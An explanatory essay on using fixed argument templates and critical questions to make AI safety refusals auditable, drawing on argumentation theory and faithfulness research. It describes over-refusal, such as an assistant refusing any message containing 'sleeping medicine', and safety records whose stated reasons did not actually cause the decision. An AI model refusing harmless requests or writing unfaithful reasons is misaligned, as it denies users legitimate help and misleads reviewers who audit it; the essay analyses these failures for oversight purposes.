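# Structured argument templates and the auditability of AI safety judgments

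## What is an argument template, and what would make a safety judgment auditable?

An argument template is a fixed set of fields that a language model must fill in when it reasons about a decision. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants and software agents that send emails or move money for a user. The fields might include the facts the model relies on, the harm it predicts, an objection with a reply, and a verdict. A record is a completed template stored for later checking. Researchers have recently tried such templates on safety judgments, which are a model's decisions to answer, partly answer, refuse or act, based on possible harm.

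Few of these decisions are a plain yes or no. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant where the elevator is and supplies a picture of flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator could get the user hurt, and a refusal would leave them in a burning building without directions. The sensible reply warns the user and points to a safe way out. If the user asks whether to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the assistant first has to find out what the extinguisher contains. He and colleagues therefore have their system choose whether to allow, warn, review (ask or verify first) or refuse. For agents, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts proposed steps into execute, ask and refuse. The reasons for asking a person are ordinary, such as two items having similar names or a payment lacking an amount.

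Many current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likens this to thinking out loud. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out √(25 + 144) = 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13 and answers 30 cm. Nobody told the model which steps to write down, whereas a template fixes at least the questions it must address.

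### One refusal, written three ways

Suppose a user writes that his mother keeps waking at night, and asks how much of her sleeping medicine he can put in her tea without her tasting it. The assistant might reply only "I can't help with that." A reviewer who later reads the log can see that the assistant refused, but not why.

With free-form reasoning, the log might also contain a paragraph like this: "He wants to give another adult a sedative without her knowledge. She could take too much, and she has not agreed to take it. He may be a worn-out carer, so I should point him to her doctor, but I should not state a dose."

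A short template would hold much the same thoughts in a different arrangement:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts relied on | The user wants to put sleeping medicine in his mother's tea so that she does not taste it. |
| Expected harm | Overdose or a fall, borne by the mother, who has not agreed. |
| Objection | Doctors sometimes approve hidden medicine for patients with dementia. |
| Reply | The message mentions no doctor, and a doctor who approved this would also set the dose. |
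| Verdict | Refuse. Suggest a call to her doctor. |

The free paragraph doesn't address the dementia case, and few readers would notice the gap. An empty objection field in the template is easier to notice. A computer can also sort ten thousand verdict fields, while free paragraphs would first have to be interpreted by a person or another model.

Templates in use can be much barer than this one. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) train small models to write a plan before each reply. The plan has a threat label (benign, jailbreak or leakage), an action (answer, refuse or deflect), a short list of constraints, and an optional note on whose instructions take priority. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get unsafe help out of a model, and leakage means giving away its hidden instructions. The plan has no room for objections, so it is closer to a signed commitment than to an argument.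 It is saved in the developer's log, but users never see it. Jampani and colleagues want to distinguish a model that refuses because it recognised the threat from one that refuses whenever it is unsure, since the two refusals look identical from outside.

Written reasons can influence a decision only if the model produces them first. Let x be the request, t the written reasons and y the decision. In *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, a model that reasons first draws t from p(t | x) and then y from p(y | x, t), so y can depend on t. An explanation written afterwards only has to fit a y that is already fixed. Courts have long cared about this difference. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records must preserve, points to the rule in American administrative law that judges review an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and treat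 reasons supplied later with suspicion.

The idea of a fixed form for arguments comes from informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning. Stephen Toulmin proposed a standard layout in 1958, and later writers catalogued common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, with their typical premises. Safety engineers use a similar structure in assurance cases, which are arguments that a system has some required property. Researchers studying model reasoning have found that models often do better on hard problems when they write out the steps.

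### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who favour templates tend to claim that filling one in improves the model's decisions and that the resulting record makes those decisions easier to check. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as an invented case shows.

A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that misjudges 20 of 100 test requests. The chain tries a template with the fields "main risk" and "verdict", and mistakes fall to 8, perhaps because the model now considers risk at all. But the assistant enters "possible misuse of medicine" as the main risk in every record, so a pharmacist who reads all 100 cannot tell which 8 are wrong. The chain then tries a template that asks for the exact product and the purpose the user gave. The assistant still misjudges 20 requests, but in 17 of them the record names the wrong product or purpose, and the pharmacist catches the error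 by looking at the request. The product template therefore makes mistakes easier to find, even though it doesn't reduce them. If nobody reads the records before the replies go out, the chain should use the risk template, which leads to 8 mistakes instead of 20. If a pharmacist reads every record first, the product template is better because only 3 mistakes get through.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses something close to the product template, applying explicit written rules to label model responses as acceptable or not. One rule labels any substantive reply to a sensitive how-to request as harmful compliance if it does not count as a refusal, regardless of whether it offers a safe alternative. Anyone who reads the rule can see this problem, which makes the labels easier to check, but they stay wrong until somebody rewrites the rule.

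### What a reviewer needs from a record

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system decides. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. A single safety judgment is auditable to the extent that a reviewer can check from the record whether the model decided for sound reasons. Auditability matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents behave as intended, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming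 harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

To audit a safety judgment, a reviewer needs both a record and a standard to judge it against. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires anyone who makes a claim about an agent to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this requirement because it specifies none of these things. The reviewer must also be able to read the record, check its statements against facts, and compare it with the records of other cases, and the reasons in the record must have influenced the decision.

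A readable record needs more than tidy formatting. When Brandes checked decision records against a schema, a machine-readable list of required fields, the software accepted one whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Real notices can be nearly as empty. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms filed under the EU's Digital Services Act to justify restricting content, and found that in 18 of them no free text gave a reason why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, but the failure is easy to recognise. Brandes tests a record by whether a reader can explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. A reader of the tea record can do all four. For instance, they can see that the refusal covers an amount for secret use and does not accuse the son of being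 a poisoner.

Whether a reviewer can check a statement depends on how the model words it. A reviewer can compare "wants to put sleeping medicine in his mother's tea" with the user's message, but "the user has bad intentions" is too vague to compare with anything. To address this, the system built by He and colleagues writes separate statements for the source fact, the condition that governs the help, and the rule that applies. It can then mark the words or the part of the image that support the decision. The reviewer still needs the original request because a false record passes every mechanical check, as Brandes shows with constructed examples. Trust in a record also depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes in its definition. This matters for safety judgments because the model under audit writes the record.

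Fixed fields help most when comparing cases. Jampani and colleagues imagine a new version of a model that gives in to slightly fewer attacks but also labels many more harmless prompts as jailbreaks. A test that measures only resistance to attacks would show an improvement. The threat labels would also show the increase in false alarms, which helps the developer find the training data that needs work. But fixed fields lose detail. AuditPlan's three labels would put the son's question under jailbreak, alongside elaborate attempts to trick the model, because none of the other labels fits a harmful request.

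### Consistency and faithfulness

The causal tie is harder to establish, because a record can look perfect without it. Suppose the assistant learned in training a crude rule to refuse any message containing the words "sleeping medicine". It receives the son's question, fills in the template exactly as in the table above, and refuses. Every entry is true and the verdict matches what the assistant does, but the hidden dose and the missing consent did not affect the decision. The next day a woman asks whether she should take her own sleeping medicine with food. The assistant refuses her too, and produces an equally neat record about the danger of overdose. A reviewer who had seen only the son's record would have approved the reasoning and wrongly predicted that the assistant would answer the woman.

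The son's record is consistent, in that its contents agree with what the model then does, but it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasons cause the decision. Even a correct decision does not show that the written reasons caused it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deals with models that may answer medical questions correctly while citing concepts that do not govern their behaviour.

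One way to test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer is to change them and see what happens. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a passage arguing for a different conclusion into the model's own reasoning, then lets the model continue. If neither its later reasoning nor its answer changes, the paper finds no causal influence. (It reserves the word "faithful" for outputs that pass this test and are also consistent.) In the tea record, a tester could replace the first entry with "The mother has asked for the medicine in her tea because it tastes bitter" and delete the claim that she has not agreed. A model that still refuses, and gives no reason for setting the new facts aside, was probably not relying on the old ones. This isn't certain, because a decision can rest on several reasons that are each sufficient. For example, the risk of overdose might justify withholding an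 amount whatever the mother wants.

Barez and colleagues divide the requirement into narrower conditions. A step has causal relevance if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion has causal dependence if it rests on the stated steps rather than on something unstated. The account is complete if it discloses all the critical causes, though it need not describe every internal computation. They add soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of the field, but do not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. In the triangle example, causal dependence can fail if the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the wrong sum into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint.

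Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the decision but does not guarantee that they will. Jampani and colleagues measure consistency, meaning how often the reply matches the planned action, and explicitly do not claim that the plan reflects the model's inner workings. Experiments on faithfulness have had mixed results. Han and colleagues judged about half the outputs of twelve open models unfaithful, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations do help an observer predict what they will do. An auditor can check consistency by running a script on stored records and replies, but testing faithfulness requires access to the version of the model that made the decision and permission to run it again with altered inputs or reasons.

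## How do argumentation schemes and critical questions test a decision?

A model's written reasons can be bad even when they cause its decision, so a reviewer also needs a way to judge whether they support it. Argumentation theory offers a standard breakdown of an argument into parts, which lets a reviewer see when one is missing, and lists of questions about the usual weak points of each kind of argument.

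### Toulmin's six parts

Toulmin's layout divides an argument into a claim, data, a warrant, backing, a qualifier and a rebuttal. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) reconstruct his standard example in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. The claim is that a man named Harry is a British subject. The data are the facts that support the claim, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing supports the warrant, in this case with a provision of law. The qualifier, such as "presumably", expresses how strongly the data support the claim. The rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the claim even though the data are true, for instance that Harry has become an American citizen.

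A refusal has the same parts. In the record about sleeping medicine in a mother's tea, the claim is that the assistant should refuse, and the data are that her son wants to hide the medicine from her. The objection about dementia patients is a possible rebuttal. But the record leaves out the warrant, which is the rule that an assistant should not help anyone drug another adult in secret, and the backing, which is the source of that rule. Most readers supply the rule themselves without noticing. A reviewer, however, has no stated rule to check against the developer's policy. A template with fields for warrant and backing would solve that.

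The layout is the same for every argument, which limits its use as a test. A model can fill in "rebuttal" with any exception, including a far-fetched one that is easy to dismiss. A reviewer can't tell from the layout which exceptions the model should have addressed.

### Walton's schemes

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, compiled his argumentation schemes from examples of everyday argument, such as appeals to an expert's opinion. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard questions that can defeat the argument if its defender answers them badly. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), the catalogue he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, describes 60 main schemes.

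Arguments of this kind are usually defeasible, meaning that they justify a conclusion for now but new information can overturn it. For example, if a user asks which chemicals are dangerous, one might conclude that she is probably worried about an accident, but her next message could show otherwise.

The most useful scheme for deciding whether to help someone is practical reasoning, which argues from a goal to an action. *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (Walton and Godden, 2005) lists five premises and five critical questions for this scheme, paired as follows.

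| Premise | Critical question |
|---|---|
| Goal: I want to bring about A. | Do I have other goals that could conflict with A? |
| Alternatives: as far as I know, A requires at least one of the actions B₀, B₁, … Bₙ. | Are there other ways to bring about A? |
| Selection: I have chosen one of these, Bᵢ, as acceptable or as the most acceptable. | Is Bᵢ an acceptable option, or the best one? |
| Practicality: as far as I know, nothing unchangeable prevents me from doing Bᵢ. | Is it possible for me to do Bᵢ? |
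| Side effects: bringing about A is more acceptable to me than not doing Bᵢ. | Does Bᵢ have bad side effects that I should consider? |

The conclusion is that I must do Bᵢ. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) takes a shorter version from the 2008 catalogue, with only two premises, that there is a goal and that a certain action is a means to it. The shorter version's questions address mostly the same issues.

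Neither version includes a reason the goal is worth pursuing. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, added one. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) summarize the resulting scheme, value-based practical reasoning, in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. Its premises are that circumstances S hold, that action Act would then achieve goal G, and that G promotes value V. The conclusion is to do Act.

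This scheme has sixteen critical questions. An opponent can ask, for example, whether S is the case, whether Act would achieve G, whether G serves V, whether another action would serve V equally well, or whether Act would damage some other value. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a travel assistant that offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. Both would promote pleasure, but the user picks Miami because Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai, and going there would conflict with something else she cares about. Another user who agreed with her on every fact about both resorts could still reasonably choose Dubai. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, discuss the problems of treating reasoning about actions as if it were reasoning about beliefs.

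Argument from consequences is simpler. Its premise is that an action would have good or bad results, and its conclusion is that somebody should or should not do it. In Calvo Figueras and Agerri's wording, one critical question is whether the results will really occur, how likely they are and what evidence supports this. Another is what other consequences deserve attention. Many refusals have this form: "If I answer, somebody might get hurt, so I should not answer."

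### One request, worked through

Suppose a user sends an assistant only the question "Which household cleaning products must never be mixed?" The assistant proposes to answer and fills in the practical reasoning scheme to justify doing so.

| Premise | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help the user clean without poisoning anyone. | Assumed. "Must never" suggests a safety purpose, but the user gives no reason for asking. |
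| Alternatives | Name the dangerous pairs, advise against mixing anything, or refer the user to the labels. | Assumed. There may be other options. |
| Selection | Name the common dangerous pairs and explain the danger. | A judgment, which depends on the comparison of harms. |
| Practicality | The assistant knows the main pairs, such as bleach with ammonia and bleach with acidic toilet cleaner. | Assumed, but a reviewer can check it against product labels. |
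| Side effects | Preventing accidents matters more than keeping the list from a possible poisoner. | A judgment, which depends on the comparison of harms. |

The only fact given is the wording of the question. The rest is assumption or judgment, which is normal for a one-line request but easy to overlook in a free-form paragraph.

The next field compares the harms of answering and refusing. An answer tells someone who wants to make a poisonous gas which products to mix, but the labels carry the same warnings, so that person gains very little. If the assistant refuses, someone cleaning a small bathroom may pour toilet cleaner onto bleach, and both they and a child in the next room may breathe the gas. The labels could prevent this too, but someone planning harm has more reason to look up the information than someone who wants to finish cleaning, so a refusal mostly hurts the person cleaning.

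The next step is to answer the critical questions. Are there other ways to reach the goal? The user could read the labels, unless one has worn off or the user has only one of the two bottles to hand. The assistant can recommend reading labels as well as naming the pairs. Is naming the pairs the best option? "Never mix any cleaning products" is shorter and covers pairs that a list might miss, but it doesn't tell the user which mistakes are emergencies. A better reply would give the general rule first and then name the worst pairs. Can the assistant name them? It can name the common pairs, but it should admit uncertainty about a brand it does not recognise. Are there bad side effects? Apart from misuse, a user may conclude that every pair missing from a short list is safe, so the reply should say that the list is partial. Does the assistant have conflicting goals? It should avoid helping anyone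 hurt others, but nothing in the message suggests that this user wants to.

The verdict is to answer. Three of the five questions changed the content of the reply but not the decision. Scoring verdicts only as right or wrong would not capture this benefit.

The verdict would reverse if the user had written, two messages earlier, that he wanted to make his flatmate ill. The goal entry would be false, even though the question about cleaning products would be identical. If he had instead written that he had already mixed two products and was coughing, the assistant should still help, but should first tell him to get into fresh air and call for medical help.

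None of the five questions directly addresses the fact about the flatmate. They test the assistant's goal and means but assume it has understood the situation. The value-based scheme does better here because it includes the circumstances S as an explicit premise, so an opponent can ask whether S is true. For this request, S would be that the user is cleaning at home and does not know which products are dangerous together. Someone checking S would have to reread the conversation and would find the message about the flatmate.

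### What does an unanswered question do?

Suppose a reviewer of this record asks, "Could the user be planning to poison someone?" The record contains no proof that he isn't. It is unclear whether the question alone defeats the argument for answering, or whether the reviewer must first produce some evidence of such a plan.

Gordon and colleagues describe two competing theories of how a critical question affects the burden of proof, the duty to support a point or else lose it. On the shifting burden theory, asking the question moves the burden to the person who made the argument, and the argument fails unless that person gives an appropriate answer. On the backup evidence theory, the questioner must support the question with evidence before anyone has to respond.

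Each theory would cause problems if an assistant applied it to every critical question. Under the shifting burden theory, asking "could someone misuse this?" would defeat the case for almost any reply, including a recipe that calls for a sharp knife. An assistant that refused whenever its case for answering failed would then refuse many harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. A user could defeat a refusal just as easily by asking "what makes you think I mean harm?" The backup evidence theory prevents both problems, but it makes it hard for a reviewer to challenge a real gap in a record when they have no way to find out what is missing.

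Walton and Godden take a position between the two. They accept that asking a question defeats the argument until its defender answers, but a modest answer can restore it. Asked about alternatives, for example, the defender may reply that she can't think of any others. The questioner then has to bring something new to show that this answer is inadequate, such as an alternative the defender overlooked.

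They also observe that people can ask the same question in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, "are there other ways to do this?" is a request to look again. In the strong sense, it is a rhetorical question that implies there is another way, and whoever asks it should be ready to defend that claim. In conversation, tone and context usually show which sense the speaker intends. A printed field in a template has neither, so the designer has to decide what a blank or perfunctory entry means.

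### How Carneades divides the burden

Gordon and colleagues built Carneades, a formal model with working software, in which each theory is right about different critical questions. The model turns critical questions into extra premises of the argument and sorts all the premises into three types. An ordinary premise always needs support. An assumption counts as true until somebody questions it. An exception is a circumstance that would defeat the argument, but it has no effect until somebody supports it.

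More exactly, every statement in a dispute has a status. Someone has merely stated it, someone has questioned it, or a decision-maker has accepted or rejected it. A statement is acceptable if the arguments so far satisfy the standard of proof that applies to it. An argument can be used only if all its premises hold, and whether a premise holds depends on its type and its status:

| Type of premise | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
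|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds if acceptable | Holds if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Holds unless acceptable | Holds unless acceptable | Fails | Holds |

In the last row, an exception "holds" when nobody has established the exceptional circumstance, so the exception does not block the argument.

Gordon and colleagues demonstrate the sorting with argument from expert opinion. The ordinary premises are that the person is an expert in the field and that she made the claim. The assumptions are that she is credible and that she based the claim on evidence, because experts generally satisfy both. The exceptions are that she is unreliable or that other experts contradict her. They are treated as exceptions because it is easier to show one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there has never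 been any, and because the burden should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence.

Now suppose that an assistant refuses the question about cleaning products on the grounds that the answer would reveal how to make a poisonous gas and that the user intends to hurt someone. The user's intention could be any of the three types:

- As an ordinary premise, it needs evidence from the start. The conversation contains none, so the refusal fails and the user gets an answer.
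- As an assumption, it supports the refusal for as long as the user keeps quiet. If he asks why the assistant suspects him, the assistant has to produce evidence or give way. Users who argue get answers, and users who politely accept the refusal do not.
- The assistant could also drop the intention from its premises, refuse because of the gas alone, and treat a harmless purpose as an exception. The refusal then stands until the user supports his claim to a harmless purpose.

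For a question that millions of people could ask while cleaning, the ordinary premise seems right. For a request that could lead to far more harm, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a developer might reasonably refuse on the hazard alone. Carneades can express either policy, but Gordon and colleagues say that the choice of premise type is a policy issue that depends on the domain. Their two reasons conflict in this case. The user has the best access to evidence about his purpose, which suggests that he should carry the burden of proof. But he can't prove that he has no bad intentions, while the assistant can point to a threatening message if there is one, which suggests that the assistant should carry it.

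A template that raises every critical question in every case also removes the distinction between ordinary premises and assumptions. In the model, the two differ only while nobody has questioned them, as the "Stated" column shows. Once questioned, an assumption needs just as much support as an ordinary premise. A developer who wants the assistant to give users the benefit of the doubt would have to make some fields conditional, to be completed only if something in the conversation raises the issue. Walton and Godden see no general duty to ask every critical question. They hold that an argument should be able to withstand all of them, but that people often have good practical reasons to leave some unasked.

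Carneades has a separate setting for how much evidence is needed to establish an exception, with several standards of proof to choose from. Under the weakest, a scintilla of evidence, one usable argument in favour is enough. Under the "best argument" standard, some argument in favour must outrank every usable argument against. Under "dialectical validity", there must be an argument in favour and no usable argument against. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant "I am a nurse", which anyone can type. If a scintilla is enough, that sentence establishes a professional exception and the refusal no longer holds. Under dialectical validity, one good reason to doubt the claim, such as an earlier message in which the user described himself as a schoolboy, would keep the refusal in place.

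Gordon and colleagues show the effect of these settings with a murder trial. The prosecution proves the killing and the malice, which are ordinary premises, while self-defence is an exception. A witness then testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, which is enough to raise the exception and defeat the murder charge. A second witness testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony outweighs the other, the self-defence claim succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution must persuade the jury that it is false, but fails in a civil court, where the defendant must show that it is true. The evidence is the same in both courts, so the outcome depends on the rule about who loses a tie. An assistant's verdict depends on a similar rule when the signs of a user's purpose are evenly balanced, and an auditor can't assess the verdict without knowing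 that rule.

Carneades may not fit this use. Its designers made it for persuasion, where somebody defends a claim that has already been made, and left open whether it would suit deliberation, where people start from a problem and look for a solution. A finished record that defends a verdict resembles persuasion, but an assistant still deciding between a full answer, a partial one and a refusal is deliberating.

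### Incomplete lists and borrowed authority

Critical questions can only expose the weaknesses that somebody thought to ask about, and there is evidence that the standard lists leave out a lot. Calvo Figueras and Agerri generated critical questions for 21 passages from political and moral debates, both by filling in the templates from the 2008 catalogue and by having two open language models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, propose questions freely. They kept a proposed question only if it was relevant to the passage, concerned one of its arguments, and had an answer that could make that argument less acceptable. Of the 207 valid pairings of a model's question with an argument, only 52 matched a question from the catalogue.

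The catalogue's largest gap was definitions. About 16% of the valid pairings involved a request to define a term more precisely, and the catalogue's questions for these arguments included no such request. In the cleaning example, the list of dangerous pairs gets longer if "household cleaning products" includes drain opener and swimming-pool chlorine, and none of the five questions for practical reasoning would lead the assistant to notice. Exceptions made up 18% of the catalogue's questions but only 3% of the models', and only 28% of the 495 questions that the models proposed were valid. These models were weak by current standards, so the low yield is weak evidence of what newer ones can do, but the gaps in the catalogue don't depend on the models' quality.

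Walton and Godden had already accepted that the lists of critical questions are incomplete. They held that good answers to all the questions do not guarantee a good argument, and that a critic can still ask whether the premises are acceptable, whether they support the conclusion well enough, and whether some other consideration counts against it. This suggests treating a template's fixed questions as a minimum and adding an open field for anything else that could defeat the verdict.

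Designers can also write better lists of critical questions for particular fields. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, a survey by Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), includes a scheme for proposing a medical treatment. Its questions cover whether the treatment has already failed for this patient or caused side effects, whether the patient's condition rules it out, and whether there are alternatives. The general scheme would not prompt anyone to look up the patient's history. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call for schemes specialised for ethical reasoning for the same reason. For safety judgments, an obvious addition would be "Has this user said anything earlier that reveals a purpose?"

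A more philosophical worry is what gives a scheme its authority. Walton found his schemes by studying how people argue, and people often argue badly. His catalogue includes argument from popular opinion, though a belief's popularity is often a poor reason to hold it. In *Justification of Argument Schemes* (2005), Walton recalls that a doctoral student, Wen Xue-Feng, asked him how the schemes were constructed, which he took as a question about their justification as well as their origin.

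His answer, as Walton and Godden summarise it, is partly pragmatic. New information can always overturn a defeasible argument, and whether the argument is acceptable depends on context, so no purely systematic proof can show that a scheme is sound. A scheme is justified by how it works in a discussion where people ask and answer questions. It creates only a presumption, which the critical questions are meant to remove when it is undeserved. Godden and Walton, in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, likewise defend schemes as norms for arguing, not just descriptions of how people argue. Another approach, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute to the logician Henry Prakken, treats most schemes as defeasible rules of inference and uses a logic to evaluate the arguments. Computer scientists who take this approach often represent critical questions as attacks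 in a network of arguments and calculate which arguments survive.

Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, finds the critical-questions approach easy to teach and use but not fully satisfactory in theory. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, argues that tying the questions to schemes has harmed research on schemes. This debate matters less to a developer, because a template can use good questions wherever they come from. But the worry about authority does apply to the rules that a model cites in its records. A refusal can fit the scheme for practical reasoning perfectly and still rest on a bad policy, and a reviewer who checks only the fit will approve it. The developer has to defend the policy separately, by supplying what Toulmin calls backing.

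### When may the questioning stop?

Every answer can prompt another question, so no argument would ever be acceptable if its defender first had to deal with every possible question. For example, if the assistant says that product labels already carry the warnings, a critic can ask how many people read labels. If the assistant then cites a survey, the critic can ask who was in the sample.

Walton and Godden reply that people can close a defeasible argument only provisionally, relative to a particular body of information. They rely mainly on a rule about burdens. Once the defender has given an answer, the critic has to show what is wrong with it, and the questioning ends when one side cannot meet its burden. For an assistant, the body of information is the conversation so far plus what it knows or can look up. It reaches a verdict on that basis and reopens the matter if the next message contains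 something new, such as the remark about the flatmate.

This reply works well between two people with different interests, because the critic has a reason to keep questioning. In a template, the same model usually plays both roles. Gordon and colleagues point out that the theory allows this, since a single agent can argue both sides of a question by switching roles. But a model that asks itself about alternatives and writes "none that I can think of" has met its burden under Walton and Godden's rule, and no opponent is present to suggest an alternative. A whole record could consist of such answers and still satisfy the theory. Having a person or a second model ask the questions would restore the missing opponent.

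### Do people agree on which scheme a text uses?

Two reviewers who assign the same reasoning to different schemes will ask different questions and may reach different conclusions. This risk is greatest for the schemes that matter most to safety, because almost any decision to help or refuse involves a goal, some consequences and a value, and so could fit more than one scheme.

*Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people agree on which scheme an argument uses. Two trained annotators worked on the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, which earlier work had broken down into 505 steps from premise to conclusion. They used a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to label the steps with the 60 main schemes of the 2008 catalogue. Both annotators labelled the same random 10.2% of the steps, about 50, and their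 agreement on these gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.723.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If chance would give 10% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.72 means that the annotators agreed on about 75% of cases. By a common convention this counts as "substantial". It is a good result for a choice among 60 labels, although 50 steps make a small sample.

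Other projects that Visser and colleagues review did worse or had to simplify the task. Annotators with minimal training, using a different set of schemes, scored a kappa of 0.1, which rose to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. Another team cut the list to three broad schemes and still got scores ranging from 0.364 to 0.848. Careful instructions and training seem to matter a great deal, and a company that gives untrained reviewers a list of schemes shouldn't expect a kappa of 0.7.

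Annotators in the Clinton–Trump study disagreed about how to label one of Clinton's arguments. She said that she would pay for her proposals by raising taxes on the wealthy, and that it was time for the wealthy to pay their fair share. One annotator labelled this practical reasoning because it promotes a goal, and the other labelled it argument from values because it appeals to fairness. Both readings are sensible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme would accommodate both because it includes a goal and a value. The annotators couldn't choose a value-based version of practical reasoning because the guidelines covered only the main schemes.

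Later work suggests that choosing a scheme is harder than using one. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave two annotators the scheme for each argument and asked them to fill in its slots from the text, agreement was 0.88 over 174 slots. But both annotators gave up on 9 of the 60 arguments because they could not see how the text fitted the scheme that earlier annotators had assigned. Agreement was only 0.65 when they judged whether critical questions were valid.

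Language models have also had difficulty choosing the right scheme. *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein, 2025) tested two models on sorting arguments into just four schemes, including consequences and values. One was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the other was BERT, an older and much smaller model trained for the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score per scheme ranged from 0.33 to 0.72, depending on the method and the debates. Guiding GPT-4o-mini through a shortened version of the decision tree lowered its score on ethical debates from 0.63 to 0.44. These models are far behind current ones, and the test used only ten arguments per scheme from each set of debates. Still, a developer who wants software to label free-form reasoning by scheme should measure its accuracy first.

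A template avoids much of this difficulty because the developer chooses the scheme in advance and the model only fills in the slots, the task on which people agreed best. The developer should also settle the exact wording, because records that follow different versions of a scheme would be hard to compare. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note in *Argumentation Schemes* that several schemes circulate in subtly different versions.

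The choice of scheme determines what the model has to consider. If the assistant argues for refusing the cleaning question purely from consequences, it must say how likely the harm is and what other consequences matter, which should lead it to consider the person in the bathroom. But neither of the scheme's questions concerns alternatives, so the assistant could weigh a full answer against a flat refusal and never consider a partial answer. The practical reasoning scheme does include a question about alternatives, which leads to partial answers and safer substitutes. A template for safety judgments based only on argument from consequences would omit that question.

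## Do critical questions and fixed formats improve model reasoning?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics, logic puzzles and political debates, and little of it concerns safety. Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method has helped. The results still matter for templates, because a model does similar things when it lays out premises, questions them and fits the result into a template's fields.

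### Critical-Questions-of-Thought

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, turned Toulmin's layout into a checking procedure with four steps:

1. The model plans its reasoning as premises and conclusions, without answering yet.
2. It answers eight critical questions about the plan.
3. If at least seven of the eight answers are positive, it moves on. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the model moves on with its latest plan regardless.
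4. It answers the user by strictly following the plan.

Four of the eight questions are whether the plan starts from clearly defined premises, whether evidence or accepted facts support those premises, whether logical connections link the premises to the conclusion, and whether those connections are valid. The other four are whether the plan avoids fallacies, whether the conclusion follows, whether the reasoning fits established knowledge, and whether the result is plausible. Unlike Walton's questions, all eight are the same for every problem. None is specifically about exceptions, which are covered only by the question about plausibility.

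The researchers tested the procedure on five models from 2024, using 20 reasoning and 20 maths questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They compared the resulting answers with each model's ordinary answers and with its answers after the prompt "Let's think step by step". GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the table gives the averages.

| Model | Reasoning: critical questions | Ordinary | Step by step | Maths: critical questions | Ordinary | Step by step |
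|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.95 | 8.6 | 8.55 | 9.8 | 9.25 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9 | 8.45 | 8.25 | 9.65 | 8.75 | 8.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4 | 8.05 | 7.5 | 9.55 | 8.95 | 9.35 |
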